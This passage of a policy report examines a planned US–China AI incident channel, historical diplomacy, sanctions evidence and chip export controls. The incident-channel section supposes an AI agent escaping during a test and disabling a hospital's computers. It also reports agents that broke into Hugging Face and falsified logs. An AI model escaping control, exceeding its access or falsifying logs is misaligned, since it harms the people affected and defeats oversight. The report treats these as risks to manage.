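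Even the narrower version needs definitions that neither government has published. As TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out, they still have to decide which actions count as major and how much human participation is enough. Without a stricter definition, an officer who spends ten seconds approving a list of targets chosen by an AI system counts as "involved". Neither government has explained how it would check the other's compliance, which would be difficult because the software is inside secret military systems.

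The Chinese account was more general. In Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xinhua reports that Xi urged the two countries to prevent security risks from AI and keep it "under human control", with no mention of military operations. China's official summary of the meeting also announced work on an "action plan" for a stable relationship, while the White House had not released its own summary when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared. The public evidence for a military understanding therefore comes mostly from Bessent's interview. The interview may reflect a real agreement, but the Lima statement is more certain because both presidents affirmed it.

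Kimmel also warns that the two governments can interpret broad language differently. In July Xi called for AI that is "secure and controllable". An American official might take that to mean protecting users, while a Chinese official might mean protecting China's own technology from foreign interference. Likewise, both governments can sincerely endorse "human control" and still expect different things from each other.

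Trump has said that Xi plans to attend the G20 summit in Miami on 14–15 December, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026). Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* notes that this would be their fourth meeting since May. Neither report mentions any new agreement on AI.

### How the incident channel would work

An AI agent run by an American company could escape during a test and shut down the computers of a hospital in Shanghai. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA a similar example of an incident that the channel might handle. The two governments have yet to arrange most of the steps needed for a Chinese official to learn that the shutdown was an accident.

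Someone at the company has to notice the escape and connect it with the hospital. Companies can already do part of this because they monitor their own agents. But the agents that broke into Hugging Face falsified logs, so a victim may understand what has happened before the company does.

The company then has to tell Washington. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need systems requiring the major AI companies to report serious incidents. Karson and Koh also consider reporting within each country underdeveloped, though both countries have something to build on. China's 2025 emergency response plan lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) already tests models before release under agreements with major developers, and the administration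 has told it to set standards for responding to AI incidents.

Officials next have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to pass on. The governments have not said which incidents would justify using the channel or what information they would share (InfoCom, *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ*, 2026). Experts have suggested different thresholds. Triolo thinks a likely trigger is an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Chan expects the governments to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm. Karson and Koh would require a danger to life or property that calls for an urgent, large-scale response. A break-in that damaged nothing would qualify under Triolo's threshold but not under the other two.

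They also disagree about deliberate attacks. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, includes them among the incidents that the governments might discuss, while Karson and Koh would handle clearly hostile acts by a state through other channels. An advantage of their narrower version is that an official who receives a message does not first have to work out whether it is a warning or an accusation.

A warning from Washington has to reach someone in Beijing who understands it. Calls on the existing defence telephone line need 48 hours' notice, according to Karson and Koh, and the people at either end are not AI specialists. One of their suggestions is to pair the State Department and CAISI with China's foreign ministry and the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's main AI regulator. Technical staff could then talk directly without waiting for political leaders. Sisson would make an exception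 for incidents that affect nuclear command systems, so that both leaders hear of them quickly. The September announcements do not specify which offices will run the channel or when it will open.

Beijing will also want to check the American message. It could compare the times and internet addresses in the message with the hospital's own records, without access to the model. Stronger proof might require logs that reveal how the agent works or how the company caught it. Triolo told VOA that the channel's survival would depend on how the governments protect sensitive information. Karson and Koh would restrict messages to technical facts and leave out intelligence and any judgement about who was responsible. Neither government has published a procedure for checking messages.

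Finally, both sides have to act. The company can shut the agent down, Chinese engineers can block it, and Beijing can decide not to retaliate. Under Karson and Koh's design, the channel would be voluntary, so a warning would not oblige the recipient to act. The September texts do not require a reply.

### How much a warning is worth

Analysts at Tsinghua CISS also worry that a government could mistake an AI accident for intentional escalation. An attacker can claim that an attack was an accident, so a warning about an accident is informative only if accidents are more likely than deliberate attacks to prompt such a warning.

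Suppose Beijing initially thinks there is a 30% chance that an attack from the United States was an accident. It expects Washington to send a warning in 80% of accidents but in only 20% of deliberate attacks. These numbers are invented. Out of 100 such attacks, Beijing would expect the following:

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Deliberate attack | 14 | 56 | 70 |
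| Total | 38 | 62 | 100 |

Of the 38 attacks that come with a warning, 24 are accidents. A warning therefore raises the probability that an attack is an accident from 30% to 24/38, or about 63%.

Suppose also that Beijing retaliates whenever it thinks an attack was more likely deliberate than accidental. Without the channel, it would retaliate all 100 times, 30 of them by mistake. With the channel, it would retaliate only when no warning arrives, which cuts the mistakes to 6 but leaves 14 deliberate attacks unanswered, at least until it learns more. The channel therefore reduces total harm unless an unanswered attack does more than about 1.7 times as much harm (24/14) as a mistaken retaliation.

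The result depends on how much more often accidents produce warnings than deliberate attacks do. If a hostile government sent a false warning with 80% of its attacks, the probability would stay at 30% and the channel would be useless. If checking exposed three-quarters of the false warnings, so that only 5% of deliberate attacks came with a believable warning, the probability would rise to 87%.

Poor reporting at home also weakens the channel. If companies noticed or reported accidents so slowly that only 40% produced a warning in time, a warning would raise the probability to just 46%, and Beijing would still retaliate.

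Once a channel exists, the absence of a warning is also evidence. In the original example, the chance of an accident falls from 30% to about 10% if no warning comes. A company that hides an accident, or doesn't notice it, could therefore make its own government look guilty. This is a reason to build domestic reporting before either side relies heavily on the channel. Karson and Koh would start on domestic reporting and the channel at the same time, because reporting systems may take too long to mature.

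### Unanswered calls and a broken pledge

A hotline can carry a warning only if the other side answers. In 2023, after a Chinese balloon crossed the United States, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to call his Chinese counterpart on the defence telephone line, but China's military did not connect the call, according to Kimmel. Karson and Koh write that calls on the Beijing–Washington hotline also went unanswered after the 1999 bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade and after a 2001 collision between two military aircraft near Hainan.

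China's suspension of talks after Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in 2022 did similar damage less directly. China cancelled several of the military dialogues around the defence line but never formally closed the line itself. Karson and Koh judge that the cancellations made the line effectively unusable.

Whether an AI channel would fare better depends partly on why Beijing refused contact. In 1999, 2001 and 2023, both governments already knew the central fact, and Beijing showed anger or avoided pressure by refusing to talk. After an AI accident, the caller may have information that the recipient badly needs, such as how to stop the agent, so refusing the call would hurt the recipient. This gives some reason to expect Beijing to accept the first message. If patients had died in the Shanghai hospital, though, public anger might soon make it hard for Chinese officials to be seen talking to Americans.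 They could more easily accept a written warning that requires no conversation.

Karson and Koh would put civilian agencies in charge of the talks because military contacts are especially sensitive to political shocks, though they acknowledge that no US–China channel is immune. The events of 2022 offer limited support for this distinction, since China suspended climate talks as well as military ones.

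The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which the US and Chinese militaries discuss safety at sea and in the air, is a more encouraging precedent. Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes standing AI talks informed by it, and concludes that the countries can sustain such talks if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. China also cancelled the maritime meetings after Pelosi's visit, but they resumed in 2024. That is a respectable record for a forum meant to learn from past incidents, but an emergency line has to work during the weeks when the other side is most likely to refuse contact.

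Washington also worries that Beijing will demand concessions in return for taking part, as it has with earlier arrangements. Karson and Koh think the best protection is for both governments to fear AI accidents about equally, since neither would then be doing the other a favour. They see signs of this fear in both governments. The Trump administration ordered stronger oversight of frontier models after Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos, and Xi recently singled out "technological loss of control" as a concern. An emergency plan that assigns work to ministries is somewhat stronger evidence of fear than official speeches, which are weak evidence.

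The 2015 cyber pledge failed for different reasons. During a state visit by Xi, the two governments promised not to conduct or "knowingly support" hacking to steal trade secrets for the benefit of their own companies. Kimmel describes the agreement as short-lived and unenforceable. Whether a theft broke the pledge depended on the thief's intent, which neither government trusted the other to judge. An accused government could deny knowing about the hackers or claim they were after something else.

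Bessent's rule on "major military actions" and any guardrail with similar terms would be open to the same kind of argument. The incident channel is less exposed because its members don't promise to refrain from anything. They can still lie or stay silent, but a single false warning would not end an agreement the way a discovered theft can.

### Kimmel's poll and unofficial talks

If officials begin regular talks, they need topics on which progress is likely. In Kimmel's 2026 poll, the seven former US officials and six Track II or AI safety experts gave each topic separate 1-to-5 ratings for its value and for the chance that government talks would make progress on it. Some of the topics came from *Promising Topics for US-China Dialogues on AI Safety and Governance* by Siddiqui and colleagues. American and Chinese policy documents already overlap in places, such as their concern about the reliability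 of AI systems and the transparency of algorithms, though shared wording is easy to achieve.

The former officials thought talks were more likely than not to succeed on only two topics. One was nuclear risk, on which the Lima statement had already shown that agreement was possible. The other was using new AI models to find and fix security holes in open-source software, which both countries use. The Track II group was more optimistic about nearly every topic and thought the topics were more urgent.

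Four topics ranked highest when Kimmel combined value with feasibility: the risk that AI will help people build chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons; biosecurity controls on models; risks from non-state actors; and nuclear risk. He would start with a working group on one or two subjects.

These rankings are fragile because the groups are small. If one of the seven former officials changed a rating from 1 to 5, that group's average would rise by 0.57 points. The same change in the group of six would raise its average by 0.67. The former officials included no Chinese negotiators, so the poll cannot show what Beijing considers feasible.

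The gap in optimism is also hard to interpret. Former officials have watched many negotiations fail, but mostly on other subjects. People who join Track II talks may do so because they already believe in them.

Chinese analysts have independently reached a similar view about where to begin. Tsinghua CISS divides the possible agenda into misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and risks to society as a whole. It considers misuse the most promising area and suggests confidence-building measures for cyber incidents. The protocol Bessent proposed in May also concerned misuse by non-state actors. This is the clearest overlap between the two countries' public proposals, so its absence from the September texts is surprising. One explanation is that a useful agreement would have to cover models that anyone can download, and most Chinese developers release theirs that way.

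Track II talks can help with the preparation that a short presidential meeting leaves undone. Kimmel cites Concordia AI, a Beijing-based safety organisation, which counted twelve such dialogues between China and the West. Experts can go on meeting unofficially when an official channel lapses, as it did in 2025. They can compare what Chinese and American specialists mean by "loss of control", draft a standard form for reporting an incident, and rehearse the Shanghai example to find out where a message would get stuck. Nobody has to treat their suggestions as an official offer, so a bad one does little harm.

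Participants in Track II meetings cannot open a government's incident records, order a company to report an escaped agent, or make a defence ministry answer the phone. Their conclusions may not reach the people who can. Kimmel wants officials to spend more time around these meetings and to ask outside experts for written comments on the AI dialogue, as Washington did for its new trade board with China after the Beijing summit. He also thinks AI safety advocates need to explain their ideas better to officials who have sat through years of fruitless talks. Many of these officials doubt that the two governments could agree on much smaller things than a pause in AI training, so proposals that begin with one are likely to lose them early.

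## Refusing talks: the argument and the record of past rivalries

The case for refusing all talks consists of separate claims about what a distrusted rival gains by talking, and history supports some of them much better than others.

### What a rival could gain by talking

One argument for refusing talks is that the rival will use them to gain time, and the best support for it comes from wars. Eric Min's *Words of War* (2025) recalls that Margaret Thatcher saw no use in talking to Argentina during the 1982 Falklands War, because she expected Argentina to drag out the negotiations until it was harder for Britain to use force. Ukraine's government rejected a Russian call for talks in October 2022 because it feared that Moscow wanted time to conscript soldiers and replenish its supplies, and Russian sources later confirmed that this had been the plan.

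Min, a political scientist, also collected data on 189 periods of negotiation in 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. *Negotiation as a tool of war* (McInerny 2025) reports Min's main finding that failed talks tended to prolong the war. It also reports that the fighting afterwards tended to favour the country originally attacked and matched the two sides' pre-war strength more closely. Delay therefore seems to help whichever side still has strength to mobilise, which may not be the side that stalled.

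Stalling works in a war because talks often delay an attack. With AI, both countries can keep training models while their diplomats meet. A rival therefore gains time only if the other side postpones something for the sake of the talks, such as new export controls, or stops its own work because of a promise it cannot check.

The United States made a promise of this kind in 1958, when it, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons, without inspections, while they negotiated a ban. The Soviet Union secretly prepared a new series of tests, resumed testing on 1 September 1961 and exploded more than fifty devices in about two months. The United States needed until April 1962 to restart tests in the atmosphere. President Kennedy vowed never again to accept a moratorium without inspections, but he kept negotiating.

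Hawks also expect a rival to demand concessions in exchange for talking. McGuire writes that leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and that they believe Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. People who believe this will try to win concessions rather than make them, as the Chinese delegation tried to do in Geneva in 2024. North Korea succeeded in 2007, when it refused to shut down a reactor until it recovered about $25 million that a bank in Macau had frozen under American pressure, and Washington arranged the transfer.

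But a government can turn down a demand and go on talking, as the Americans did in Geneva. A government can also refuse to talk in order to win concessions. In November 2026 Iran sent Washington a nuclear proposal but would discuss it only after the Americans had met seven demands, according to Reuters' *Iran sent nuclear proposal to the US via Qatar* (2026).

A rival may also talk in order to look responsible. The Soviet Union violated the 1972 convention banning biological weapons while serving as one of its three official custodians. The political scientist Tara Maller's *Diplomatic Sanctions as a U.S. Foreign Policy Tool* (2010) describes a related objection from critics of engagement, who think that talking to a hostile regime signals acceptance of what it does. Min agrees that talks can give an adversary legitimacy, but adds that refusing them has also become damaging since 1945, because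 international organisations and the public expect governments to negotiate. A government that refuses AI talks could therefore leave its rival with the better reputation.

There is also little evidence that withholding recognition improves a regime's conduct. The US Holocaust Memorial Museum's *Diplomatic sanctions* reviewed five reports on whether such measures help prevent mass atrocities and related abuses, and found mixed results.

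Senator Blumenthal objects to an AI channel because of the risk of theft. The US-Soviet scientific exchanges of the 1970s give him some support. Gus Weiss, a White House official who studied Soviet technology theft, later described a Soviet visitor to a Boeing factory who had put adhesive on his shoes to pick up metal samples. But factory tours are easier to exploit than meetings about accidents, and most Soviet theft relied on ordinary spies and front companies. McGuire says China now uses chip smuggling and "distillation attacks", in which a developer copies an American model's abilities by training on its answers. Neither method requires a dialogue, so cancelling talks would not stop them.

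### Two treaties that rivals broke or left

The most serious argument against talks is that they lead to agreements, and agreements bind only the side that keeps its word. The R Street Institute, which still favours talks and a crisis line, cites one treaty that a member secretly broke and another that a member openly left.

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972. Within about two years it had founded Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes that worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The convention provided no inspectors, and a member that suspected cheating had to take its complaint to the UN Security Council, where Moscow had a veto.

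The United States' losses are less obvious. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, more than two years before the convention, partly because the country already had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The convention therefore didn't take away a weapon the United States would otherwise have kept. It probably did make Western governments somewhat less vigilant, since they prepared too little for diseases that Soviet laboratories were turning into weapons.

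Refusing to negotiate would not have stopped the Soviet biological weapons programme, which was decades older than the convention banning such weapons. Contact later helped to expose it. Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Britain and the United States then pressed Mikhail Gorbachev in private, and their experts visited four of the programme's institutes in January 1991. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and ordered an end to it, though Russia never opened its military laboratories to Western inspectors.

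This is less comforting for AI. Biological weapons were worth little to a country with a nuclear arsenal, but a government that paused frontier AI because of a false promise would give up something it values highly.

Japan left the naval treaties publicly. The Washington treaty of 1922 allowed Japan three tons of battleship for every five that the United States or Britain had, and limited new battleships to 35,000 tons each. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would withdraw. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, which displaced about 64,000 tons. R Street argues that the other navies had by then spent years planning around limits that their rival no longer accepted.

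This did put them at some disadvantage. Even after Japan had left, the United States began two battleships at 35,000 tons, the limit in a new treaty it had signed with Britain and France. But that treaty let its members raise the limit if an outsider exceeded it, and they did so in 1938. A promise not to strengthen American bases in Guam and the Philippines probably did more harm, since Japan captured both within six months of attacking Pearl Harbor. Yet the treaty was not the only obstacle to strengthening them, since the House of Representatives voted down money for Guam's harbour in 1939, more than two years after the promise had lapsed.

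If the United States had refused to negotiate in 1921, it would have faced an unlimited naval race with Japan, a much poorer country. It could have won only if Congress had paid for the ships, which was doubtful so soon after the First World War. The talks also gave the Americans useful intelligence. Their codebreakers read Japanese telegrams and learned that Japan would settle for 60% of American naval strength while its delegates were still demanding 70%.

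### North Korea after 2002

Supporters of engagement usually cite North Korea and Iran, because each country's nuclear programme grew after a flawed deal ended.

Under the Agreed Framework of October 1994, North Korea froze its plutonium reactor at Yongbyon and stopped building two larger ones. The United States promised 500,000 tonnes of fuel oil a year and, with its partners, two modern power reactors. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, monitored the freeze and guarded about 8,000 used fuel rods, which held enough plutonium for roughly five bombs.

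In October 2002 American officials confronted North Korea with evidence that it was secretly working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb. Washington and its partners stopped the oil shipments a month later. By the end of December North Korea had expelled the inspectors, and in January 2003 it announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The Bush administration at first refused to negotiate with it one-on-one. When North Korea let American visitors see the storage pond in January 2004, the rods were gone. North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, with a yield below one kiloton. By September 2017 it had carried out five more tests, and the last yielded well over 100 kilotons.

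Hawks argue that North Korea cheated first and that the deal only rewarded it for waiting. John Bolton, then a senior State Department official, later wrote that the intelligence about enrichment was the hammer he had been looking for to shatter the agreement. North Korea had cheated, but by ending the deal over enrichment, Washington opened a faster route to a bomb, through plutonium. The plutonium in the rods was available within months of the inspectors' departure, while North Korea did not show foreigners a working enrichment plant until November 2010.

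The United States could perhaps have confronted North Korea about enrichment and kept the freeze, although nobody knows how long it would have lasted. Later talks persuaded North Korea to shut the Yongbyon reactor again in July 2007, and it stayed off for about six years. North Korea tested two more bombs during that time, so a deal could slow its production of plutonium without persuading it to give up nuclear weapons.

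### Iran after 2018

Iran is a better documented case, because inspectors kept measuring after the 2015 nuclear deal broke down. Neither talks nor pressure alone explains the deal. Berman (2010), in *Toward An Economic Warfare Strategy Against Iran*, complained that Iran was using the pause created by President Obama's outreach to advance its nuclear work. Good Authority's *Trump and Rubio dismantled US diplomacy. It's making the Iran war harder* points out that Iran agreed to limits in 2015 only after many countries had joined in punishing sanctions, which took long diplomatic work to arrange.

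The IAEA repeatedly found Iran within those limits until President Trump left the deal on 8 May 2018 and restored American sanctions. Iran began to exceed the limits about a year later. A bomb usually needs uranium enriched to about 90%, and enriching it to 60% takes most of the work required.

| Date | Highest enrichment | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 3.67% | Limit set by the deal |
| July 2019 | About 4.5% | 14 months after the United States left |
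| January 2021 | 20% | Weeks after the killing of a leading Iranian nuclear scientist |
| April 2021 | 60% | Days after sabotage at the Natanz enrichment plant |
| June 2025 | 60% | Iran holds 440.9 kg at this level when Israel attacks |

The IAEA's yardstick is about 42 kg of enriched uranium per bomb, so 440.9 kg would be enough for ten if Iran enriched it further. Drezner, in *How not to sanction* (2022), calls the 2018 sanctions one of the most prominent failures in the history of sanctions. He finds that they imposed crippling costs on Iran without producing any observable concessions.

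Hawks reply that the pressure was never properly tested, because Iran made its largest increases in enrichment after Trump had lost the 2020 election, and President Biden enforced the oil sanctions loosely. They add that the enrichment limit would have expired around 2031 anyway, so Iran could have waited. The timing is a fair point, but Iran had already exceeded the limit in 2019, under full pressure, and its parliament ordered the move to 20% while Trump was still in office. Neither Trump nor Biden obtained a stricter limit than the one Washington had given up.

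Israel and the United States then bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, destroying or badly damaging most of them, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Hawks can fairly say that no negotiation had achieved that. But the strikes also ended inspections at the bombed sites. IAEA staff had been inspecting Iranian facilities almost daily, but by November 2026 they had been unable for more than a year to verify the location or condition of the 440.9 kg of highly enriched uranium, The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports. They had also lost track of about 8,600 kg of less enriched uranium. Iran has not let them inspect another enrichment plant that it has declared at Isfahan.

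A larger war began on 28 February 2026 with American and Israeli attacks that killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The fighting wound down with a ceasefire in April. The United States and Iran signed a memorandum in June, but it soon collapsed over the Strait of Hormuz, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). Since then the United States has blockaded Iranian ports while Qatar and Pakistan try to restart negotiations. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's national security council, said on 31 October that Iran was considering whether to keep its long-standing ban on nuclear weapons if fighting resumed, but had not decided, according to i24NEWS (2026).

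In November the mediators were reportedly proposing to cap Iranian enrichment at 3.67%, the same limit as in 2015. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *Iran Has Not Been Holding Talks Concerning Its Nuclear Program Lately* (2026) reports that Iran denied discussing its nuclear programme at all. If the mediators succeed, Washington will have recovered its old limit after two military campaigns. The limit may matter less now that Iran has lost most of its plants, as a hawk could argue, but inspectors are not allowed in to check.

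Either side in a rivalry can suspect the other of using talks as cover for hostile plans, and any new talks between Iran and the United States now have to overcome the suspicion left by earlier ones. President Masoud Pezeshkian said on 4 December 2026 that Iran was ready to talk, but that the United States had attacked it three times during earlier negotiations. Amar Ujala (2026), an Indian newspaper, also relays an Axios report that the United States had since August refused every offer from the United Arab Emirates to put American officials in touch with Iran's Revolutionary Guards.

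### The missile crisis, the hotline and the test ban

Relations between Washington and Moscow, by contrast, improved after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. On 20 June 1963 the two governments agreed to set up a hotline. On 25 July they and Britain initialled a treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which they signed on 5 August. McGuire says earlier nuclear negotiations between Washington and Moscow had produced no substantive results. He thinks the fright of the crisis taught both sides a sense of responsibility that China's leaders have never had occasion to learn.

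Danger clearly helped convince both leaders that they needed a faster line of communication. At the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a long letter from Nikita Khrushchev took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy in full. On the last day, Khrushchev had his reply read out on Moscow radio to save time.

Pressure explains the removal of the missiles better than it explains the agreements of 1963. An American naval blockade and the threat of an invasion pushed Khrushchev to withdraw them. But Kennedy also promised publicly not to invade Cuba, and his brother Robert secretly told the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey. The blockade ended in November 1962, months before the two governments agreed on the hotline or the test ban, and neither agreement was a Soviet surrender.

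Earlier talks had given the leaders a proposal to work from. Their diplomats had been negotiating a test ban since 1958, and the Americans and British had offered a partial version in August 1962, two months before the crisis. In June 1963 Kennedy announced that the United States would refrain from testing in the atmosphere as long as other countries did the same, much the kind of gesture Osgood had recommended. Khrushchev accepted a partial ban within weeks.

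China's history suggests that danger alone leads to agreement more slowly. In March 1969 Chinese and Soviet troops fought over an island in the Ussuri River, and over the following months Soviet officials hinted at a nuclear strike. When the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to telephone Beijing, the Chinese operator refused to connect him. Kosygin met Zhou Enlai at Beijing airport in September, and border talks began in October, but the Chinese leadership was still frightened enough to leave the capital that month. The two governments did not settle most of their border until 1991. McGuire is therefore too quick to say that China has had no comparable experience, although few of its present leaders would have been old enough to take part in the decisions.

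The hotline, a teleprinter link, proved useful during the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, President Johnson used the line to tell Moscow that the aircraft he was sending towards the area were going to help the ship. An AI incident channel would let rivals explain their actions to each other in a similar way.

### What statistics show about cutting ties

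Each side can pick the individual cases that suit its argument. Maller tried to avoid this by examining more than 100 episodes in which the United States imposed sanctions on another country. She reports in *Diplomacy, not sanctions, will help* (Gulf News) that the probability that sanctions would fail rose from 42% to 73% when Washington closed its embassy. In *Diplomacy Derailed* (2010), she argues that a government without an embassy loses information about its target, ways to communicate with it and influence over it. This, she says, makes it harder to work out which people to punish and to tell them what they must do to end the punishment.

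But governments close embassies in the worst disputes, where sanctions would probably have failed anyway. This selection problem could explain all of the difference Maller found. Suppose, for example, that sanctions fail in 80% of hard cases and 30% of easy ones, and that closing the embassy has no effect.

| | Hard cases | Easy cases | Expected failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases with the embassy closed | 86 | 14 | 73 |
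| 100 cases with the embassy open | 24 | 76 | 42 |

The sorting here is extreme, but milder sorting would produce the same result if hard and easy cases differed more in how often they failed. If hard cases failed 95% of the time and easy ones 20%, hard cases would need to make up only about 71% of the closures and 29% of the rest. Researchers can adjust for differences they can measure, such as the target's wealth, but how determined a ruler is to resist is much harder to measure.

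Maller's main example has the same weakness. Between 1980 and 1989 the United States isolated Libya and made little progress against its support for terrorism. After contact resumed in 1999, Libya accepted responsibility for the Lockerbie airliner bombing, compensated the victims' families and gave up its weapons of mass destruction. Michael Chaitkin draws a similar lesson by comparing Libya with Iraq, though he also wants governments to get better at hurting targets that refuse to bargain. But Libya had lost its Soviet patron in the meantime. It also announced its disarmament in December 2003, nine months after the United States invaded Iraq, and hawks give the invasion much of the credit.

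Malis (2021), in *Conflict, Cooperation, and Delegated Diplomacy*, avoided the selection problem by using the routine rotation of American ambassadors to isolate changes of ambassador that had nothing to do with a quarrel. Ambassadors normally serve for three years. If one arrived in a country three years ago, the post is about 25 percentage points more likely to change hands this year, whether relations are good or bad. The data cover most of the world from 1960 to 2014.

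Malis estimated that a change of ambassador raised the risk of a new militarised dispute with that country in the same year by 2.2 percentage points, and cut American exports to it by about 10%. A militarised dispute can be anything from a threat of force to fighting. The estimate for disputes is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from just above zero to about 4.4 points. Malis found an effect even though the interruption is mild compared with closing an embassy, since a deputy takes charge and the gap typically lasts about 100 days.

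Malis attributes the effect to the ambassador's role inside the American government. When soldiers overthrew Peru's president in 1968, some in Congress and the administration wanted to suspend aid and cut ties, but the ambassador persuaded Washington to recognise the new government, and negotiations continued. A hawk could object that an official who works hard to protect a relationship may also argue against pressure that the other side deserves. Still, Malis gives better evidence than Maller that contact itself reduces conflict.

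A government that cuts contact has to rely on coercion, so it also matters how often economic sanctions work. The best-known data come from *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues, 2007), which covers 174 cases. It scores each case from 1 to 4 on two measures: how far the target did what the sanctioning country wanted, and how much the sanctions contributed. It multiplies the two scores and counts 9 or more as a success. By this standard, sanctions succeeded in about 34% of cases. They worked in about half of the attempts to obtain a modest policy change, but in only 21% to 31% of those with more ambitious goals.

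*International Conflict Resolution After the Cold War* (2000) notes that people on both sides of the argument cite the 34% success rate for sanctions. Pape (1997), in *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, reviewed the 40 successes among the 115 cases in an earlier edition and accepted only five. He thought that force or the threat of it had decided 18 of the 40, and that in eight the target had never made the concessions. The National Interest's *Serious About Sanctions* argues in reply that pessimists overlook less famous successes, and that sanctions tend to work better against allies than against adversaries. The second point offers little support for using sanctions against Beijing.

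Selection also makes sanctions look weaker than they are. A target willing to give way may do so when threatened, so no sanctions follow and the case never enters the data. Suppose that in 100 disputes, 40 targets yield to a threat and 20 of the remaining 60 yield to sanctions. The recorded success rate would be 33%, although coercion had worked in 60 of the 100 disputes.

But a threat can work in this way only if the target knows what it must do to avoid the punishment. Maller cites a 2011 study of almost 900 sanctions episodes in which targets met 53% of specific demands and only 18% of ambiguous ones. Specific demands may also be smaller and easier to accept, so clarity probably explains only part of the gap. Even so, a government that wants Beijing to change a particular AI practice has to tell Chinese officials which one, and what it will do if they comply.

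## Chip export controls as pressure alongside talks

Chip export controls are the US government's strongest form of pressure on China's AI developers, but it has not publicly named any safety practice that would lead it to lift them. The controls are mainly meant to keep China behind. Some supporters also hope that China will be more willing to negotiate over AI safety once it is far enough behind, while critics fear that the controls will make Chinese officials less willing to talk.

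### What the controls restrict

A country short of chips can train fewer and smaller models, serve fewer users and run fewer AI agents at once. The limit on agents matters for hacking and for AI research, where many copies of a model can work in parallel.

The first broad controls date from October 2022. A year later the Commerce Department extended them to more chips and more chipmaking tools, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023) describes. The department also began to judge chips by their computing power relative to their size, because designers could get round the old test by slowing the links between chips. In December 2024 it added rules intended to impair China's ability to make advanced chips itself, according to *Commerce Strengthens Export Controls to Restrict China’s Capability to Produce Advanced Semiconductors* (2024) from the Bureau of Industry and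 Security, the part of the department that runs the controls.

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Chinese customers may buy, and they need an American licence for it. They may not buy the newer Blackwell chips. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that by 11 May the Commerce Department had approved sales of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, but none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s to China, though it still earned $2.4 billion in the region from weaker chips in the three months to October, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*.

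On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the Commerce Department extended the controls to rented computing power. It had previously treated renting to Chinese AI developers mostly as a warning sign. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if they know it will give companies based in China, or in a few other countries such as Russia and Iran, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit equals about 330 of Nvidia's more advanced chips, according to VOA's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*, or roughly 750 H200s. Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so any serious training project would exceed the limit.

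The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains how the rule deals with some obvious evasions. Data centres that share work count as one, so a Chinese company cannot split a large training run between them. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner later starts renting them to Chinese companies. Data centres that were already renting to Chinese companies when the rule took effect on 19 November have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to obtain a licence.

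Suppliers also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, regardless of who will use them, because American officials think smugglers are especially likely to divert chips sent there. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier reports the shipments every month. Other provisions make it harder for Chinese firms to have advanced chips of their own design made abroad.

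It isn't clear how strict the rule will be in practice. Officials will judge applications from data centres case by case, but they have not said what criteria they will use. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes the case-by-case review to mean that they are open to granting some applications. The rule may also be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Commerce Department used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that it had backed a bill to give it authority over remote access. That bill has not become law.

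Congress may soon go further. Eastland reports that by early December its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, a package Congress still has to pass. One would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict remote access. Another would require a way of tracking exported chips, and the third would tighten limits on chipmaking tools.

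### Where the controls leak

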